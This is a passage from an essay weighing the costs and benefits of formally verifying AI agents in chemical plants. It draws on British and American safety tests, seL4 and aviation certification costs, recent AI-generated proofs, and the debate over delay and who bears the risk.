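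The starting risk matters just as much. The table assumes that verification always costs $5 million and always cuts the risk by nine-tenths.

| Plants | Starting risk per year | Expected lives saved | Value | Cost ÷ value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.0018 | $0.025 million | 200 |
| 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.018 | $0.25 million | 20 |
| 1 | 10⁻³ | 0.18 | $2.5 million | 2 |
| 1 | 10⁻² | 1.8 | $25 million | 0.2 |
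| 100 | 10⁻⁴ | 1.8 | $25 million | 0.2 |

At a starting risk of 10⁻³, a British owner would probably have to pay, because the cost is only twice the benefit, while the measure would fail the American test. Under a fixed target, neither the price nor the number of plants would matter. If the target were 10⁻⁵ a year, the owner of a single plant starting at 10⁻⁴ would have to spend the $5 million. If it were 10⁻⁴, none of the hundred plants' owners would have to spend anything.

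The single plant's failure is also not clear-cut, because HSE warns that the inputs to such calculations can be wrong by a factor of three or more. The ratio here is only twice the tenfold limit, so HSE would not find the result a compelling reason to refuse unless the owner had already used pessimistic figures.

Accidents destroy equipment as well as killing people. Suppose this one would also cost the owner $1.5 billion, roughly the cost of the Texas City explosion. Under HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, which covers major hazards, the owner subtracts such savings from the cost of the measure:

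damage avoided = $1.5 billion × (10⁻⁴ − 10⁻⁵) × 20 = $2.7 million

(5 − 2.7) ÷ 0.25 ≈ 9

For the single plant, the measure still fails the American test, because lives and damage together come to less than $3 million. It now just passes the British tenfold test, but only if the owner ignores the delay before the benefits arrive. If the owner discounts future safety benefits by 1.5% a year and future savings by 3.5%, as HSE suggests, the ratio rises to about 14 and the measure fails again. Because discounting can change the result, the tenfold test can't settle close cases, though it can still identify measures that are clearly worthwhile or clearly wasteful.

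### What strong evidence used to cost

The best-known figures for a large proof come from seL4, an operating-system kernel, the core program that shares out a computer's memory and keeps other programs apart. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, lists 8,700 lines of C code and about 200,000 lines of proof. Designing, writing and verifying the kernel took about 25 person-years. Roughly 20 of these went into the proof, including about 9 spent on general tools that later projects could reuse.

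The effort also found many mistakes. Testing and early use had revealed 16 defects in the C code, and the proof revealed another 144.

Changing verified software took a lot of work too. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) cites a new feature of seL4 that took about a person-year to re-verify. It also cites evidence that a proof's length grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves, so a specification twice as long might need a proof four times as long.

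Trustworthy Systems has put the cost of verified software at $200 to $400 per line. At that price, a kernel of seL4's size would cost $1.7 million to $3.5 million, so $5 million is a plausible price for verifying a somewhat larger component.

Estimates for aviation's DO-178 standards are less reliable, because most come from companies that sell tools or advice. Synopsys, which sold bug-finding software, estimated that certification costs $25 to $100 per line of code, and up to twice that for the most critical code. At those rates, certifying a 100,000-line program would cost $2.5 million to $10 million, or up to $20 million if the code is the most critical kind. Hilderman (2014), in *Understanding DO-178C Software Certification*, wrote that the previous version of the standard had added 20% to 40% to costs.

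The estimates also differ on how steeply costs rise with the assurance level. The consultancy Afuzion argues that level B costs little more than level C, because ordinary tests of the requirements already exercise over 80% of the branches in the code. In older industry figures, developers complete 15 to 40 lines a day at level C, 8 to 20 at level B and 3 to 12 at level A. If those figures are right, each step up roughly doubles the labour.

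### Proofs written by AI

AI agents have greatly reduced the labour of writing proofs, mostly within a year. In December 2025, *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) reported high success rates for two Claude models on proofs about systems software, but warned that the time and cost were still a problem. In March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reported that language models' proofs of a typical seL4 theorem kept failing even after several rounds of corrections. By the autumn, agents had produced proofs about entire programs.

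| Software | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel (2009) | 8,700 | 200,000 | About 20 person-years |
| xv6 kernel (2026) | 6,657 | 1.6 million | Two researchers and AI agents, 102 days |
| SafeJIT (2026) | 6,500 | 485,000 | One researcher and AI agents, four weeks |

The second project, described in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026), verified xv6, a small teaching kernel whose designers had not planned for verification. Among other things, the proof establishes what may appear on the screen after a user types certain commands, even if the power fails in between. It uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and its programs. The two researchers typed 6,058 instructions to the AI agents and paid under $3,000 for subscriptions, plus the cost of renting some cloud computers.

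Even if both had worked all 102 days, the total would be less than seven person-months. The comparison with seL4 is inexact because the seL4 team had to invent much of its method, and later also proved that the kernel keeps one program's data from leaking to another, which the xv6 proof doesn't cover. But these differences can't account for most of a thirtyfold gap.

Ebner (2026) describes how agents wrote SafeJIT, a small engine for running JavaScript programs, and a proof that the engine never crashes, whatever program it runs. Ebner gave the agents 182 instructions, 68 of which only praised their work and asked them to continue.

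A smaller result supports the same conclusion. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes a proof that took about 96 hours of AI-assisted work, while experts had needed several months for a similar one. However, the AI followed a strategy those experts had already worked out, and nobody recorded how many hours people spent supervising it.

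Owners of AI agents may gain most in keeping proofs up to date, since suppliers change their software so often. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated their proof for 26 new versions of xv6. The median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two instructions, and the longest took about 12 hours. Agents' proofs can be brittle, though. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026), agents re-proved a library from the same specifications that human experts had used. The agents' proofs were often shorter but relied more on automatic search, which can run out of time on a large problem.

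These proofs make it cheaper to verify the conventional software around an agent, such as a safety monitor. None of them concerns a neural network or a chemical plant.

### What people still have to pay for

Verification stays expensive even when proofs are cheap, because writing the proof is only part of the work. Suppose that $4 million of the $5 million in the example pays for writing the proof, and $1 million for writing the specification and checking the assumptions. If AI makes the proof ten times cheaper, the total falls to $1.4 million, which is still more than five times the value of the lives saved at a single plant. Even if the proof were free, the remaining $1 million would be four times that value.

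Specifications were the slowest part of the xv6 project. Kaashoek and Zeldovich often found that a specification was too weak to support the result they wanted. They then had to strengthen it and repair everything that depended on it, and each attempt took about an hour.

Near the end, the researchers also discovered that their theorem about recovery from power failures was worthless. It assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart, so it held whether or not the kernel had saved files correctly. An agent had stated this assumption in a long design document that the researchers had not read in full.

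Ebner had a similar experience. An early version of the SafeJIT proof assumed that the processor would always detect newly written instructions and that the operating system would use only a limited range of memory addresses. Both assumptions were wrong, and each had hidden a bug. When Ebner asked an agent built on a different model to look for unrealistic assumptions, it found both within minutes. AI can therefore help check assumptions too, at least when the answers are in technical manuals.

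A program checks the proof, so people don't need to read all of it. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) examined a set of mathematical proofs that OpenAI released and calculated that a person has to read only 0.263% of the text to judge whether the theorems mean what they should. One theorem's statement is 223 lines long, but it uses 218 specially defined terms, and a reader has to compare each with its usual meaning. According to OpenAI's records, no human expert in the subject had checked this part.

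For the xv6 theorem about what appears on the screen, the corresponding part is 4,627 lines, plus a 21,000-line description of the processor. An expert has to read this carefully, and experts are scarce.

Each plant also has costs that no program can remove, because engineers still have to test its valves and calibrate its sensors. In the hundred-plant example, each plant's share of the benefit is about $250,000. If checking the assumptions costs more than that at each site, the verification fails the American test no matter how many plants share the proof.

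### The case against demanding more

Delaying an agent's use until it is verified can kill people if the agent is already safer than the operators it would assist or replace, because accidents it could have prevented will continue during the delay. Suppose a plant's human operators have a 10⁻³ chance each year of an accident that kills ten people, and an unverified agent would cut this chance to 10⁻⁴. Verification would cut it to 10⁻⁵ but would take two years.

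lives lost by waiting = 10 × (10⁻³ − 10⁻⁴) × 2 = 0.018

lives saved by verification = 10 × (10⁻⁴ − 10⁻⁵) × 20 = 0.018

A two-year delay would lose as many lives as the verification saved, and any longer delay would lose more. Self-driving cars are a real example of the harm waiting can do. Waymo's figures imply that its cars had about three fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers would have had, so a rule that had kept them off the road for another 100 million miles would have allowed about 310 more injury crashes.

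Demands for safety can grow beyond what regulators intended, as they have in Britain's nuclear industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), set up by the government, reported that the way people interpreted ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") encouraged a culture of risk aversion that added cost and time. Its final report recommended asking whether a measure is proportionate instead of whether it is grossly disproportionate. The law firm Burges Salmon notes that a court had already called the gross-disproportion test "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording".

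In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, the energy minister, Shanks (2026), accepted that the system was slow and overly cautious. The minister told the UK Parliament in March 2026 that new guidance would apply immediately and legislation would follow. If the wording changes, the owner in the example who starts at 10⁻³ and faces costs of twice the benefits might no longer have to pay. However, this evidence comes from nuclear power stations, not AI agents, and doesn't show how much delay verification would cause in a chemical plant.

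The case also depends on what else the money could do. Spending $5 million to save 0.018 lives comes to about $280 million per life. If better maintenance saved a life for every $10 million, the same $5 million would save 0.5 lives, about 28 times as many. At Texas City, repairing a gauge, an alarm and a window might have prevented 15 deaths. Even AI security experts, asked to rank priorities by importance in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), placed formal verification ninth, behind rules for what agents are permitted to do, which came third.

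### Who bears the risk, and who knows how large it is

The argument about delay assumes that the agent is already safer than the operators, which nobody can show without the evidence in dispute. To demonstrate a yearly accident rate below 10⁻⁴ from experience alone, a supplier would need about 30,000 plant-years without an accident. If the agent is no safer than the operators, waiting causes no extra deaths. Waymo could measure its advantage because ordinary drivers crash often. It also began with people in the driver's seat, and a plant can similarly get some of the benefit early by letting an agent advise its operators during the two years of verification.

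The argument about money holds only if the owner would spend the savings on something that improves safety more. A company that skips a $5 million verification could instead pay the money to shareholders. Under ALARP, an owner has to do both the maintenance and the verification if neither has a cost grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

The people who decide also bear only a small part of the loss. HSE divides the £2.26 million cost of a workplace death as follows:

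| Who bears it | Cost per death | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The worker and family | £2,012,000 | 89% |
| Government | £140,900 | 6% |
| Employer | £111,200 | 5% |

If the same shares applied to the single plant, the owner's part of the $0.25 million benefit would be about $12,000. The owner also has a strong interest in avoiding damage to the plant, and an American court might order it to pay large compensation. But the plant's neighbours bear a risk without sharing in the savings, and nobody consults them before a supplier updates its model.

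The same dispute is under way over American chemical plants. EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026) would remove requirements where no specific data show that they reduce accidental releases. E&E News' *EPA targets Biden-era chemical accident prevention regs* reports that about 1,500 existing plants would no longer have to study safer technologies. Mills and Brogdon (2026), in *EPA Proposes Rollback of Chemical Accident Prevention Rules*, add that the proposal would cut back independent audits. The Environmental Protection Network opposes the proposal and says it shifts risk from companies to communities.

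EPA's demand for data is very hard to meet for rare disasters, though it sounds reasonable. If each of 1,500 plants had a 10⁻⁴ chance of a disaster each year, together they would average about 1.5 disasters in ten years. A measure that halved the risk would reduce this to 0.75, a difference nobody could distinguish from luck.

Uncertainty about the starting risk usually strengthens the case for spending. Suppose the owner is 90% sure that the yearly chance of an accident is 10⁻⁴, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 10⁻²:

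average starting risk = 0.9 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻³

Verification that removes nine-tenths of the risk now saves about 0.2 lives, worth $2.7 million, and costs less than twice that benefit rather than 20 times. More than 90% of the benefit comes from the case the owner thinks unlikely, so an owner who used only the most likely figure would miss nearly all of it.

A risk estimate that is far too low can also make any safeguard look wasteful. No cost-benefit analysis that used AECL's unsupported one-in-100-billion figure for the Therac-25 would have justified the protective circuits that the older machine had.

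### Proving only the most dangerous functions

Designers can choose to verify only some of an agent's functions. Suppose the agent in the example has 20 functions that each cost $250,000 to verify, and two of them, pressure control and temperature control, account for 90% of the expected deaths. Verifying those two would cost $500,000, compared with $5 million for all 20.

| What the designers verify | Cost | Value of lives saved | Cost ÷ value |
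|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure and temperature | $0.5 million | $0.23 million | 2 |
| The other 18 functions | $4.5 million | $0.025 million | 180 |

Together, the 20 functions failed the tenfold test. The two dangerous ones pass it easily, even for a single plant.

Verifying a safety monitor instead of the agent can be even cheaper. At the old price of $200 to $400 per line, a 500-line monitor would cost $100,000 to $200,000. If it reduced the risk as much as verifying the whole agent would, it would pass even the American test at one plant, as long as its sensors and valves cost little extra.

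Designers can cut costs further by proving a simpler property. Ebner proved only that SafeJIT never crashes, and used ordinary tests to check that it gives the right answers. Designers can also reuse earlier proofs. An American defence project built drone software on seL4, an already verified kernel, instead of verifying a new one. Because seL4 keeps programs apart, a verified safety function can share a computer with unverified software that might otherwise interfere with it.

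This approach relies on knowing which functions are dangerous. The safety review at Texas City had ruled out overfilling the tower, so a team that followed it would have spent its money on something else.
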